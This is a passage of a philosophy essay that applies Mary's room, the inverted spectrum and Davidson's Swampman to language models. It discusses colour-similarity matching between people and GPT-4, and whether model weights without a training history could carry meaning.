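A model that fits this reply should end up with two representations of red, one from text and one from pictures. The evidence is mixed. The success of linear maps and the early matching in Gemma suggest that pictures partly give the model a new way to reach concepts it already had. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the two representations remain fairly separate, since image training did so little for the way the models handled text. None of these results shows whether a model has the kind of concept Loar had in mind, which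 involves the experience itself. Chalmers similarly holds that thinkers without senses could grasp "red" only partly, as Mary does in her room, by relying on other people's use of the word or on its relations to other colours. A model with image input might grasp it fully, but only if it had sensory experience, and he thinks it far from obvious that any model does.

Earl Conee (1994) argues that Mary gains acquaintance with the experience of red. A biographer may know every fact about a politician without having met her, and meeting her needn't add a fact to the biography. Likewise, before leaving the room, Mary knows all about the experience of red but hasn't had it. Conee's reply implies nothing about test scores, because a model could become excellent at naming colours without experiencing any of them. Passing a picture of a tomato through an encoder would acquaint the model with red only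 if the model then experienced red.

These results don't refute Jackson's original position either. In 1982 he could have agreed that Mary gains abilities and concepts when she leaves the room, because his claim was that she also learns a fact. A measurable gain in a model's information or skill is therefore compatible with every position. The dispute is over whether any of Mary's new knowledge is of a non-physical fact, and we can't determine that from test scores.

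The shape-counting task illustrates a point physicalists often make, that a benefit from looking doesn't always mean a fact was missing. The program specifies every fact about the picture, yet the model still benefits from seeing the picture. Jackson could reasonably reply that Mary could work out the number of rectangles from the program with a pencil, but that no amount of working out would tell her what red is like.

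### Jackson changes his mind

By 1998 Jackson had given up the argument and become a physicalist, though no experiment had persuaded him. In 1982 he had held that the brain causes qualia but that qualia have no effects on the physical world. If so, when Mary gasps and says "So that's what red is like", her brain alone makes her say it, and she would say it even without qualia. Her reaction, and ours when we imagine her, is therefore a poor reason to believe in qualia.

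Jackson still had to explain why Mary seems to learn a new fact. His answer, given most fully in a 2003 paper, was that an experience of red represents things as being a certain way, and that what the experience is like depends entirely on how it represents them. Seeing represents many things at once. For example, we can't see a tomato's colour without also seeing roughly where it is. In his view, when Mary first has this kind of experience, she thinks she has discovered a special property of the experience, but redness is only a property that the experience attributes to the tomato. Jackson also came to agree with Lewis that she gains abilities.

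Image input could matter most on this view, because researchers can study how a network represents things. The hex code #FF0000 gives a colour without a location. The CLIP encoder in Merullo and colleagues' experiment produced 144 vectors for each picture, one for each cell of a 12-by-12 grid, so it provided information about colour and location together. That is a step towards what Jackson described, but he also thought the state had to play the right part in producing beliefs about one's surroundings, and captioning hardly tests this.

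### Mary as a witness against machine consciousness

Mary's room also appears in the debate over machine consciousness. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) argues that language models can describe themselves as conscious simply because consciousness is a topic in their training text, and invokes Jackson's distinction between knowing about an experience and having it. This is a good reason not to accept a chatbot's claim to be conscious without other evidence, but it doesn't show that models have no experiences. Mary is also an odd example of a mind without experiences, since she has seen black, white and grey all her life.

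In *From Maps to Metabolism*, Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue more broadly that running a program could never be enough for consciousness. They are physicalists who think consciousness depends on physical processes such as metabolism, by which a living thing keeps itself going. They argue that computation is only a description somebody applies to a machine, and that a description is not the thing it describes, just as a map is not the land. Mary might seem to support their case, because she has a perfect description of seeing red but has never seen red.

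But Mary knows everything about metabolism too. If her case shows that computation can't amount to experience, it also shows that metabolism can't, and Bishop and Nasuto's own theory fails along with the one they attack. Someone could avoid this by saying that Mary lacked only an ability or a concept, but functionalists could say the same.

Mary's case is also about somebody who reads a description of a process, but functionalists think a system has to carry the process out. Mary's brain doesn't carry out the process of seeing red until she leaves the room. Bishop and Nasuto would answer that a computer never carries out a computation in the required sense, because what it computes depends on how an observer interprets it. Their case depends on their arguments for that claim. Mary's case doesn't support it, because functionalists can accept everything Jackson said about her ignorance and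 still reject the claim.

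## The inverted spectrum: matching colour structures without labels

Jackson used Mary's case to argue against physicalism. The inverted spectrum is a more direct threat to functionalism, because it describes two people whose experiences have the same causes and effects but feel different.

Locke imagined two men whose experiences of violets and marigolds are swapped. Both can tell the flowers apart, and both call violets "blue" and marigolds "yellow", so they never disagree about a flower's colour. Locke thought nobody could discover the swap, because one man's mind can't pass into another man's body to see what the eyes produce there.

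Philosophers now usually swap red with green and call the two people Invert and Nonvert. When they look at a tomato, both say "red", but Invert has the kind of experience that Nonvert has when looking at grass.

### The argument against functionalism

Ned Block and Jerry Fodor were the first to use such a case against functionalism, in 1972. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* gives the argument in roughly this form:

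1. If functionalism is true, then, necessarily, two people who are functionally alike are also mentally alike.
2. Invert and Nonvert could be functionally alike and still have different experiences when they look at a tomato.
3. Therefore, functionalism is false.

The dispute is about the second premise. To be functionally alike, Invert and Nonvert must do more than behave alike. Their experiences must also have the same causes and the same effects on beliefs, memories and actions. A functionalist can therefore accept that two people might behave identically and see colours differently, as long as something in the causal workings of their minds also differs.

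Block supports it with a story about surgery, which Ross retells in *Spectrum Inversion*. Surgeons swap red and green in your visual system, and the next day strawberries look green. You learn to call them red again, with effort at first and then automatically, though you remember that they used to look different. Decades later, amnesia erases your memories of the surgery and of how things looked before it. You now think, talk and act like anyone else, but strawberries still look to you the way limes did before the surgery. Your experience of a strawberry has the same causal role as it did then, but it feels different.

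Daniel Dennett has raised doubts about stories like this. After the amnesia nothing seems wrong to you, and one explanation is that the long adjustment restored your original colour experiences.

Block designed another case to avoid this objection. On Inverted Earth the sky is yellow and grass is red, but people call the sky "blue" and the grass "green". Someone puts inverting lenses in your eyes and takes you there. Everything looks normal to you, so you have nothing to adjust to. Block argues that after 50 years your word "blue" will mean yellow, as it does for your neighbours, and your experiences of the sky will represent it as yellow. A functionalist who defines experiences by their links to things in the world would have to say that the sky now gives you the experience of yellow, although it looks just as it did when you arrived.

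These stories make the second premise vivid, but it is hard to say what would establish it. Block and Fodor pointed out that the swap is coherent, meaning we can't find a contradiction in it just by thinking. But a coherent description can still be of something impossible: nobody could work out by thought alone that gold has atomic number 79, yet nothing with a different atomic number could be gold.

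If coherence were enough to refute functionalism, philosophers could use a simpler case, the zombie, which is functionally just like a person but has no experience. The inverted spectrum adds something to the argument only if it is less far-fetched than the zombie, which is why facts about real colour vision matter.

### Colour space is lopsided

Colours differ in hue, lightness and saturation, or vividness. Colour scientists arrange them in a solid, with hue running around the outside, lightness increasing from bottom to top, and saturation increasing from the middle outwards. If the solid were perfectly regular, Invert's colours could be Nonvert's rotated halfway around it, and all the similarities and differences among the colours would stay the same.

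The colour solid is irregular. The most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues, so after a half-turn Invert would say that the most vivid "blue" things are lighter than the most vivid "yellow" ones, which would puzzle everyone else. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green. A half-turn would squeeze the bluish reds into the smaller range of yellowish greens, so Invert would be unable to tell some of them apart. Darkening makes the problem worse, since dark yellow looks like a different colour, brown, while dark blue still looks blue.

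In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer identified three swaps that avoid the problem with vivid yellows. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the third combines the two. The other irregularities would still reveal each swap, though some would be easy to miss in everyday life.

Sydney Shoemaker, who defended the possibility of inversion, replied that we can imagine people who see only in black, white and grey. Swapping their light and dark shades would preserve the similarities between shades. Block replied that functionalism is supposed to be true of every possible creature. If some creature had a regular colour space, its colours could be inverted undetectably. Functionalists could then hardly claim that our experiences are functional states while that creature's are not.

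David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argued in 2000 that every possible space of this kind must be lopsided, in which case neither reply works. In *Perceptual spaces and their symmetries*, Vattuone, Wachtler and Samengo (2021) measured the human colour space with experiments in which people discriminated and matched colours. But no study of human vision could establish a claim about every possible space, because even a perfect measurement would apply only to people.

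Colour perception does vary slightly between people. In a 1968 experiment with 50 people, the wavelength that looked pure green, neither bluish nor yellowish, ranged from 490 to 520 nanometres. Light that looks pure green to one person can therefore look distinctly bluish to another. This difference is detectable, because the two people would describe the light differently if asked.

### A network with its colours swapped

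An experimenter could support the second premise by producing an inverted pair, since whatever actually happens is possible. Hebishima, Arakaki and colleagues (2022) tried this with a small neural network in *Mathematical definition of public language, and modeling of will and consciousness*.

The network receives three numbers, for the amounts of red, green and blue light that reach the eye, and produces three numbers in the same format. It has 2,903 parameters. Hebishima and colleagues trained it on five colours (red, green, blue, white and black), once to reproduce each colour and once to turn red, green and blue into their complementary colours. When the input was pure red, the first version produced a slightly impure red and the second produced a green. The researchers took the output to be the colour the observer experiences, and concluded that inverted qualia can arise in the same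 network with different parameters.

The simulation leaves out the experience. It outputs three numbers, and only the researchers' label makes them a quale. If that label were enough, a photo editor that turns red into green would have inverted qualia.

The network built by Hebishima and colleagues also lacks most of the functional organisation that the argument is about. They suggest that both observers would answer "red" if asked, but the network has no part that names colours, compares them or acts on them. As it stands, its two versions respond differently to the same input, so they are not functionally alike.

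Someone could add a naming stage to each version and train both to say "red" when red light comes in. A functionalist would then reply that the numbers in the middle are two codes for the same colour, just as one shop might list red paint as item 1 and another as item 7. Nothing in the simulation counts against this reply.

### Matching two tables with the labels off

Researchers can also look for swaps among real people. The comparisons of colour tables in Mary's case can't reveal such swaps, because they assume that one person's red matches another's, which is what Locke questioned.

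Gromov–Wasserstein alignment does not need this assumption. It takes two tables of distances, removes the labels, and searches for the pairing of items that best preserves the distances. It has many uses besides colour. For example, according to *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data* (2025), researchers have used it to match words across languages without translated text.

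Let *Dᵢⱼ* be how different one person finds colours *i* and *j*, and let *D′ₖₗ* be how different another person finds colours *k* and *l*. The matching *T* is a table of weights, in which *Tᵢₖ* says how strongly the first person's colour *i* goes with the second person's colour *k*. The software looks for the *T* that makes this sum as small as possible:

cost = Σ |*Dᵢⱼ* − *D′ₖₗ*|² *Tᵢₖ* *Tⱼₗ*

The sum runs over every choice of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. If *T* matches *i* with *k* and *j* with *l*, any difference between the distance from *i* to *j* in one table and the distance from *k* to *l* in the other adds to the sum.

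Suppose two people judge the distances between four colours, each with a weight of ¼. Both put red and green 8 apart, yellow and blue 6 apart, and red and green each 5 from yellow and 5 from blue. Matching every colour with itself gives a mismatch of zero, but so does swapping red and green, because they are the same distance from each of the other colours. The distances therefore can't show whether one person's red is the other's green.

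Now suppose green and yellow are only 4 apart in both tables. Matching every colour with itself still fits perfectly, but the swap no longer does.

| First person's pair | Distance | Pair it goes with after the swap | Distance | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red–yellow | 5 | Green–yellow | 4 | 1 |
| Green–yellow | 4 | Red–yellow | 5 | 1 |
| Red–blue | 5 | Green–blue | 5 | 0 |
| Green–blue | 5 | Red–blue | 5 | 0 |
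| Red–green | 8 | Green–red | 8 | 0 |
| Yellow–blue | 6 | Yellow–blue | 6 | 0 |

The sum counts each pair in both directions, so it includes four squared gaps of 1. Each has a weight of ¼ × ¼, or 1/16, so the total for the swap is 4/16, or 0.25. Every other incorrect one-to-one matching has a total at least as high, so the correct matching clearly has the lowest.

If the second person is instead Invert, tomatoes look to her the way grass looks to Nonvert, so she puts tomatoes and lemons 4 apart, and grass and lemons 5 apart. The matching with zero mismatch now pairs her tomatoes with Nonvert's grass, while matching tomatoes with tomatoes gives a mismatch of 0.25. The software has detected a swap that neither of them may have noticed. It can do this only because the colour space is asymmetrical, which is also why philosophers doubted that such a swap could stay hidden.

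Four colours have 24 possible one-to-one matchings, but 93 colours have about 10¹⁴⁴. The software therefore starts from hundreds of random matchings, improves each one step by step, and keeps the one with the smallest mismatch. It can also split a colour's weight among several partners. The researchers then put the labels back and calculate the matching rate, which is the share of colours whose strongest partner is the same colour.

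### People compared with people

In *Is my "red" your "red"?*, Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) used the method on 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 people with colour blindness, nearly all of whom probably had the red–green kind. Participants saw two of 93 colours for a quarter of a second and rated how different the colours were.

Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, counting each colour paired with itself. That was too few to make a table for one person, so the researchers pooled the answers of 128 people at a time. They compared 20 random pairs of groups for each of the three combinations.

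| Groups compared | Same colour is the best match | Same colour is in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| Colour-typical with colour-typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Colour-typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

Within each kind of vision, the software nearly always matched a colour with itself or with something very close to it. It did hardly better than chance when matching colours between the two kinds, although the tables were fairly similar overall, with a correlation of 0.66 in one typical comparison. The colour-blind participants put reds close to greens, which is probably why the matching failed.

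Part of the failure may come from the rating scales. The colour-typical participants gave ratings from 0 to 7, and the colour-blind participants from −4 to +4, with no zero. People may spread their answers differently over the two scales, and the method is sensitive to the sizes of the distances as well as their order. *Correspondence of high-dimensional emotion structures elicited by video clips* (2025), which applied the method to emotions, describes how to deal with this by giving both tables the same spread of values before matching them. Still, red–green colour blindness should bring reds and greens closer together, so the difference between the groups is probably real.

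The good match among colour-typical people is weaker evidence against Locke's swap than it seems. If one person in ten were inverted, each random group of 128 would contain about 13 inverted people. Pooling would blend their answers with everyone else's, so both groups would have nearly the same table and the software would match red with red. The study could have detected a swap between the groups, but there was no reason to expect one because people were assigned to them at random.

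Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet compare individuals but plan to. They estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 judgements, which would take about eight hours at the pace of their experiment. It would be worth doing, because people's colour structures seem to vary. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers made a separate map of 58 colours for each participant, and each map was especially good at predicting that participant's further judgements.

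With enough data from each person, the method could rule out a swap that moves colours to places with different neighbours or distances. If Invert's and Nonvert's tables matched only when red was paired with red, a straight swap of their reds and greens would be very unlikely. The method couldn't rule out a swap in a perfectly regular colour space, where several matchings fit equally well. It also couldn't detect a difference in feel that left every distance unchanged. For example, one person's colours might all feel unlike anyone else's but be related in the usual way. The University of Tokyo (2025), where some of the researchers work, described the question of whether we see colours the same way as "impossible to answer at present".

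### People compared with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

A companion study by Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023), *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, compared the same human ratings with those of two language models. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the 93 colours as hex codes and asked them to rate the difference between the colours in every pair. They did this five times and averaged the answers. For comparison, they also calculated the distances between colours with two standard formulas, one based on the amounts of red, green and blue light (RGB) and the other on the CIELAB colour space (LAB).

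| Compared with colour-typical people | Correlation | Colours matched correctly (of 93) | Matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 | 11.8% |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5 | 5.4% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4 | 4.3% |
| Chance | – | 1 | 1.1% |

GPT-4's correlation is only slightly higher than the LAB formula's, but its matching rate is much higher. Two tables can correlate highly because reds differ from blues in both, even if the similarities among the reds are too different to match each red correctly. The gap in matching rates suggests that GPT-4 was probably not just putting the hex codes into one of these formulas. The LAB formula may have done badly partly because it was designed for small differences between similar colours, and the ratings also covered large ones.

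GPT-4's table did not match that of the colour-blind participants. Only one of the 93 colours was paired with itself, which is what chance would produce. In this respect GPT-4 resembled people with typical colour vision more than colour-blind people do.

GPT-4 matched people better (91%) than two groups of people matched each other (51%), but this doesn't mean that GPT-4 sees colours more like a person than another person does. The difference is probably due to noise in the comparison between groups, where only about five participants in each group judged any given pair of colours. The comparison with GPT-4 used all 426 colour-typical participants, or about 16 for each pair, and GPT-4 rated every pair five times.

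This method does not always produce high matching rates. *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception* compared how people judged materials by eye with how they described them in words. The resulting tables matched for broad categories of material but not for individual items.

As with the colour tests in Mary's case, GPT-4 may have learned from images as well as text. But GPT-4 Vision, which was given patches of colour instead of codes, had a slightly lower matching rate than GPT-4. GPT-3.5, which learned only from text, matched few colours exactly, though its mistakes tended to involve similar colours.

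### Whether the relations are all there is

Even if researchers eventually match two individuals perfectly, colour for colour, we could still ask whether tomatoes look the same to both.

Allen argues in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* that matching structures don't settle whether people share the same colour experiences. He was responding to press coverage of this research, including *New Scientist*'s claim that it provided "the strongest evidence yet" that they do. Kawakita and colleagues are more cautious. They hold that two people with the same experiences must have matching structures, but not that matching structures are enough to show that the experiences are the same.

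Structuralists think that the relations between colour experiences are enough to define each one, at least if we include all the relations. *Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes an approach that defines the redness of red by its relations to other colour experiences, such as being more like orange than like blue. *How-tests for consciousness and direct neurophenomenal structuralism* accepts that this means giving up the original philosophical idea of qualia, as qualities that an experience has by itself. In some ways this is like chess, where a piece is a knight because of how it moves in relation to the other pieces. Two players could agree to use a bottle top as a knight, and the game would lose nothing.

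If structuralists are right that colour qualities are relations between colours, and those relations are part of a person's functional organisation, then the second premise of the argument against functionalism is false. Invert and Nonvert couldn't share all those relations and still experience different qualities.

The usual objection is that relations between colours explain why red resembles orange but not why red looks the way it does. Shoemaker partly agreed. According to Ross, he thought functionalists could explain the similarities between colours but not what each colour is like, which he identified with properties of the brain. On his view, brain scans might be more informative than similarity ratings. Science News' *Your red is my red, at least to our brains* describes a study in which Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels recorded the brain activity of 15 people looking at reds,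 greens and yellows, and could predict from the activity which colour someone was seeing. The brain's responses to colour varied little from person to person. Shoemaker could take this as evidence that colours look much the same to different people, but Bartels said the study couldn't answer how seeing red feels.

Perfectly regular colour spaces pose another problem for structuralists. In the first version of the four-colour example, red is 5 from yellow, 5 from blue and 8 from its opposite, and so is green. If a colour is nothing more than its distances from the others, red and green should be the same colour, but they are 8 apart and nobody would confuse them. A structuralist could answer that being 8 apart is enough to make them two colours, even though distances alone can't determine which is which. But it would be simpler if every colour had a unique position, as it probably does in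 the lopsided human space. Structuralists therefore have a reason to hope that Hilbert and Kalderon are right about all possible colour spaces.

GPT-4 strengthens the objection to structuralism. If matching tables of colour similarities are enough for matching experiences, and GPT-4's table matches ours, then GPT-4 experiences colours much as we do. Most people would find that hard to believe of a system that was comparing hex codes. Allen similarly argues that language models can produce colour structures that match people's, and that this doesn't imply they have conscious colour experiences.

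A closely matching table used to be good evidence of colour vision, because hardly anything else could produce one. Now that a language model can produce one from codes, the table is much weaker evidence that whoever filled it in has experiences at all. Philosophers could already have imagined such a machine, but the evidence became weaker only once one existed.

Some would accept, or at least take seriously, the surprising conclusion that language models experience colour. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses David Rosenthal's idea that qualitative experiences are associated with a network of representations arranged by similarity, and suggests that language models may meet this condition for colour. But Rosenthal's idea supports the conclusion only if meeting the condition is sufficient for having the experience.

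Structuralists can give a better reply, that their theory is about relations between experiences, and GPT-4's table may contain only relations between ratings. A novelist could invent towns with the same distances between them as the towns in a real county, but the invented towns still wouldn't exist. On this view, we can learn from structure which experiences something has, provided that it has some. We have good reasons to think that other people have experiences, so a match between two people can still be informative, but a match with GPT-4 leaves open whether it has any experiences at all.

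This seems right, but it makes the studies of people harder to interpret too. If GPT-4 can rate colours from what it has learned, people may do so to some extent as well. Kawakita and colleagues accept that people's ratings may reflect concepts as well as experience. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (Taniguchi, Oizumi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that sharing a language may make people's colour structures more alike. All the participants were native English speakers, and GPT-4 presumably learned mostly from English text, so a common language may explain part of the match. Comparing speakers of several languages with models trained on each of those languages would help show how much.

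Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study comparing the colour structures of young children and adults. Yusuke Moriguchi, who led the study, sees the method as a way to investigate young children's conscious experiences. Few people doubt that children have experiences, so the worry about GPT-4 doesn't apply to them. It would still help to know how much of a child's colour structure comes from learning colour words.

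Even if GPT-4 has no colour experience, it is not a counterexample to functionalism, because it is not functionally like a person. Seeing red can make someone brake at a traffic light, pick a ripe berry or remember a coat their mother used to wear. The study compared only ratings of colour pairs, which are a very small part of this causal role. A functionalist can accept that GPT-4 produces these ratings without experiencing anything, as long as the definition of colour experience requires much more than producing them.

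## Swampman: does meaning depend on history?

Donald Davidson's swampman is about whether two people with matching brains could differ in what they mean, even to the point where one of them means nothing. It differs from the inverted spectrum, which is about whether two people with matching minds could have different experiences.

In Davidson's 1987 story, he is standing near a dead tree in a swamp when lightning strikes. It reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him, made of different molecules. The replica leaves the swamp, seems to recognise Davidson's friends and greets them in English. It moves into his house and seems to write philosophy articles, and nobody can tell it from Davidson.

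Davidson still thought that he and the replica differed. The replica can't recognise his friends because it has never met them, and it can't mean house by the sound "house" because it never learned the word. He concluded that it means nothing by any of its sounds and has no thoughts.

*Retraction Watch*, a post on the blog Language Log, reprints part of the passage, in which Davidson offers the story to readers who may be tired of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks like water but is a different chemical, and argued that people there wouldn't mean water by "water". Davidson's case is more extreme because Putnam's twins still mean something by their words.

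### Why the case troubles teleosemantics

Davidson used the story to defend his own view of meaning, but it became better known as an objection to teleosemantics. On this theory, a state's meaning depends on its function, which comes from a history of selection or learning. Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske developed leading versions of the theory in the 1980s.

Supporters of teleosemantics want to explain how a thought can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of Joan, who sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat. If a thought were about whatever causes it, Joan's thought would be about cats or small foxes, and she would be right. Every other mistaken thought would be correct for the same reason.

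Functions explain how a mental state can be wrong, because a thing can have a function that it fails to perform. Natural selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, so pumping blood is a heart's function, even when the heart is too damaged to do it. Dretske held that a mental state represents what it has the function of indicating. Joan's state has the function of indicating cats, so when a fox sets it off, it misrepresents the fox as a cat.

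Natural selection can't supply all these functions. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) points out that people care about iPads, which played no part in human evolution. Many teleosemanticists therefore hold that learning can supply functions too.

Swampman has neither evolved nor learned. On the standard versions of teleosemantics, the organ in his chest pumps blood without having the function of pumping it, and none of his brain states is about anything. It seems obvious to many people that he would have beliefs, for example that it is raining. If they are right, teleosemantics is false. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey of its author's colleagues who want a scientific account of meaning, which found that this case was their main reason for not adopting the theory.

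Consciousness makes the verdict even harder to accept. If experience depends only on the present state of the brain, Swampman sees red when he looks at a tomato. Presumably it then seems to him that something red is there, so he is in a state that is about something. Dretske avoided this conclusion by denying that experience depends only on the present brain state. Others, including David Papineau, accept that a creature could have experiences that aren't about anything.

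### Accept the verdict, dismiss the case or drop the history

Millikan accepts that Swampman has no thoughts, and had described a similar accidental double in 1984. Davidson's reason was that the replica had never learned anything, whereas hers was mainly that it has no ancestors. In *On Swampkinds*, an essay from the 1990s, Millikan (2014) argues that human psychology can't cover Swampman. We can learn about people in general by studying a few because shared ancestry makes people alike, but Swampman resembles us only by accident. She adds that there is no standard for whether his brain is working properly, since if it made good soup for cannibals, that would be as much its function as thinking.

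She also argues that nothing about Swampman's present abilities could settle what his thoughts are about. Suppose he sees a woman in the garden and takes her for Davidson's wife, but she is the wife's sister. To call this a mistake, we need a reason to say that his thought is about the wife alone, and not about either sister. We can't say that it is about whoever would trigger it in normal conditions, because Swampman has no past that could make any conditions normal for him. If we allow all possible conditions, we have to include some in which perfect lookalikes would trigger it. Davidson, unlike Swampman, has a past in which he learned to recognise his wife.

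This is a good argument that Swampman's thoughts would be less definite than Davidson's, but a weaker argument that he has no thoughts at all. If he steps out of the way of a falling branch, the natural explanation is that he saw it coming. It is hard to believe that this explanation is false on his first day and true a month later.

Karen Neander, another supporter of teleosemantics, explains why we might be inclined to credit Swampman with thoughts. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has come from selection, so we are used to assuming that such things have functions, and we mistakenly assume the same about Swampman, who came about by chance. She and Millikan think that a Swampman with thoughts is imaginable but impossible, like water that isn't H₂O.

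Papineau considers the case irrelevant because he takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what thoughts are in the actual world, so it doesn't matter what an imaginary creature would have. Some critics reply that there are real cases like Swampman's. A possible example is a new mutation that improves an animal's eyesight, since selection hasn't had a chance to favour it when it first appears. Peter Schulte objects that if a creature without a history could have thoughts, then having a thought can't consist in having the right history.

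A third response is to define functions without history. On Bence Nanay's theory, a part of an animal has the function of doing something if doing it would improve the animal's chances of surviving and reproducing. Swampman's brain states could then be about branches from the moment he appears. But the theory seems to create too many functions. It would give hair the function of stopping bullets, for example, because hair that stopped bullets would improve a person's chances of surviving.

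The forum post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* describes another problem with dropping history. Drifting gas must have spelled out "1+1=2" at some moment, somewhere in the universe. If a thing can have meaning just because its structure looks designed to match the facts, then the gas meant something. James Diacoumis replies in the discussion that the gas has no parts that produce the message and use it, while Swampman has a brain full of such parts. That seems right, and it makes the structural view easier to accept.

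Nicholas Shea offers a compromise, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies to language models. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled thoughts at first, but says he acquires them as he deals with the world and learns from success and failure. On this view, Swampman lacks settled thoughts only for a short period, though his friends would notice no change when it ended.

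### The odds of a swamp model

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on a neural network and presented it as a swampman test. A human swampman may not be physically possible. Millikan reports biologists' complaint that large molecules such as haemoglobin don't form when someone just throws the parts together. She also imagines making Swampman by running Davidson's decay in reverse, and points out that his bodily processes would then run backwards too, so hamburgers would get fresher inside him.

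A swamp model would be a file of random bits that happened to match the file of a trained model. It would be simpler than Swampman because a model's weights (its parameters) are a list of numbers, and a computer can store any list.

If each of GPT-2 small's 124 million parameters takes 16 bits, its file has about 2 billion bits. The chance of producing that file by tossing a coin for each bit is roughly 1 in 10 to the power of 597 million. A trillion attempts per second for every atom in the observable universe, continued since the Big Bang, would total only about 10¹¹⁰ attempts.

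The odds remain tiny even though many different files would work equally well. For example, reordering the artificial neurons within a layer, along with their connections, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 3,072 such neurons in each, which gives about 10 to the power of 113,000 equivalent files, but this hardly changes an exponent of 597 million. Even if only four bits of each parameter mattered, the odds would still be about 1 in 10 to the power of 149 million.

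### The nearest real cases

Anyone can duplicate a model exactly by copying its file. The copy has never been through training, and it sits on a different disk, as Swampman is made of different molecules. But the copy matches the original because a computer read the original and reproduced it, whereas Swampman matches Davidson by coincidence. A supporter of teleosemantics can therefore say that the copy inherits the original's functions, just as a reprint of a novel means what the first edition meant.

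Training leaves traces in the weights that can reveal this kind of inheritance. *Independence Tests for Language Models* describes statistical tests that use two models' weights to detect whether the models have a common origin. The researchers tried the tests on 21 models with Llama 2's design, some trained independently and some adapted from Llama 2 itself. For all 69 pairs with a common origin, the result was extremely unlikely to be a coincidence. The tests would wrongly identify a swamp model as a copy, because they rule out coincidence on the grounds that it is improbable.

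Some networks have weights that people designed instead of getting them through training. In 2023 David Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Tracr, which translates short computer programs into weights for the same general type of network as GPT-2. One of their examples was a network that sorts a list. The same year, the programmer Theia Vogel chose all the weights of a tiny model by hand so that it would continue the pattern "aabaab". Like Swampman, these networks can do things they never learned to do, but he had no designer. The networks' designers gave each part a job, so the parts have functions in the same way a clock's parts do.

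Chance plays a larger role in an experiment that Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues published in 2020. They filled a large image-recognition network with random weights and never changed them. Instead they removed many of the connections, and the remaining network recognised images about as well as a smaller standard network trained in the normal way. The weights' values came from chance, but a training program selected which connections to keep by giving each one a score and adjusting the scores to reduce the network's errors.

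The closest case to swampman is from *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, a 2023 paper by Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues. They wanted to know whether networks handle new examples well because of the way training adjusts the weights. One of their methods, "guess and check", finds a network without adjusting any weights. It draws all the weights of a small image classifier at random, and redraws them all until the network labels every training image correctly. On tasks with few training images, the networks found this way did about as well on new images as networks trained in the standard way.

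Guessing is practical only for small tasks. If a random network labelled each image as if by tossing a coin, it would get *n* images of two kinds right with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ. That means about 1,000 draws on average for 10 images, but more than 4 billion for 32. (Real networks don't behave exactly like coins, so the actual numbers differ.)

Even guess and check involves selection. The procedure discards every network that fails and keeps one because it labels the images correctly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Justin Garson argues that keeping some things and not others can count as selection even if nothing reproduces. On his view, the surviving network could have functions.

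But the check doesn't change the network. Between the draw and the check, the successful network already had all its weights, and nothing had selected it yet. At that point it was probably the nearest thing to swampman that anyone has made, although people had designed its layout and it could do very little. A supporter of history-based theories could compare it to an old key that a woman finds in a drawer. If the key happens to open her shed and she keeps it for that purpose, it becomes the shed key without changing shape. An opponent could answer that the key could already open the shed before she found it.

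### Two chatbots with the same weights

Suppose a company trains a chatbot, and a random number generator happens to fill a disk with exactly the same weights. Given the same message, the chatbot and this swamp model would assign the same probability to every word. Philosophers who have applied theories of meaning to language models are committed to different views of this pair, though most don't discuss it.

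Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that a model's internal states can be about things in the world if they carry information about those things and were selected by evolution, learning or training because they carry it. The information can arrive indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because others have told them about it, and a model gets information from its training text in a similar way.

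Selection is harder to establish, because training a model to predict text rewards it only for matching the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore rely mainly on the later stage of training in which human graders reward accurate answers. An answer's accuracy depends on the world, so this stage should preserve states that carry information about the world. In a 2026 post on the Brains Blog, they add more tentatively that prediction alone may sometimes be enough, as in the network that learned Othello. They don't claim that a model with such states has a mind or understands anything.

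*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* notes that training differs from natural selection because mutations are random, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce errors. This difference probably doesn't matter for theories that also accept learning as a source of meaning, since people don't correct their mistakes at random either.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has a better objection. GPT-3 wrote impressive text before anyone trained it on graders' preferences, so it would be odd if that relatively small extra stage made the difference between meaning and no meaning. Grindrod is right that the extra stage isn't what made people wonder whether models mean anything, though a small event can make a big difference, as a signature does to a contract. Another problem is that graders reward answers they believe, so training will favour any misconception they share. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground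 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the connection between representations and the world is what matters, but says the problem is still unsolved.

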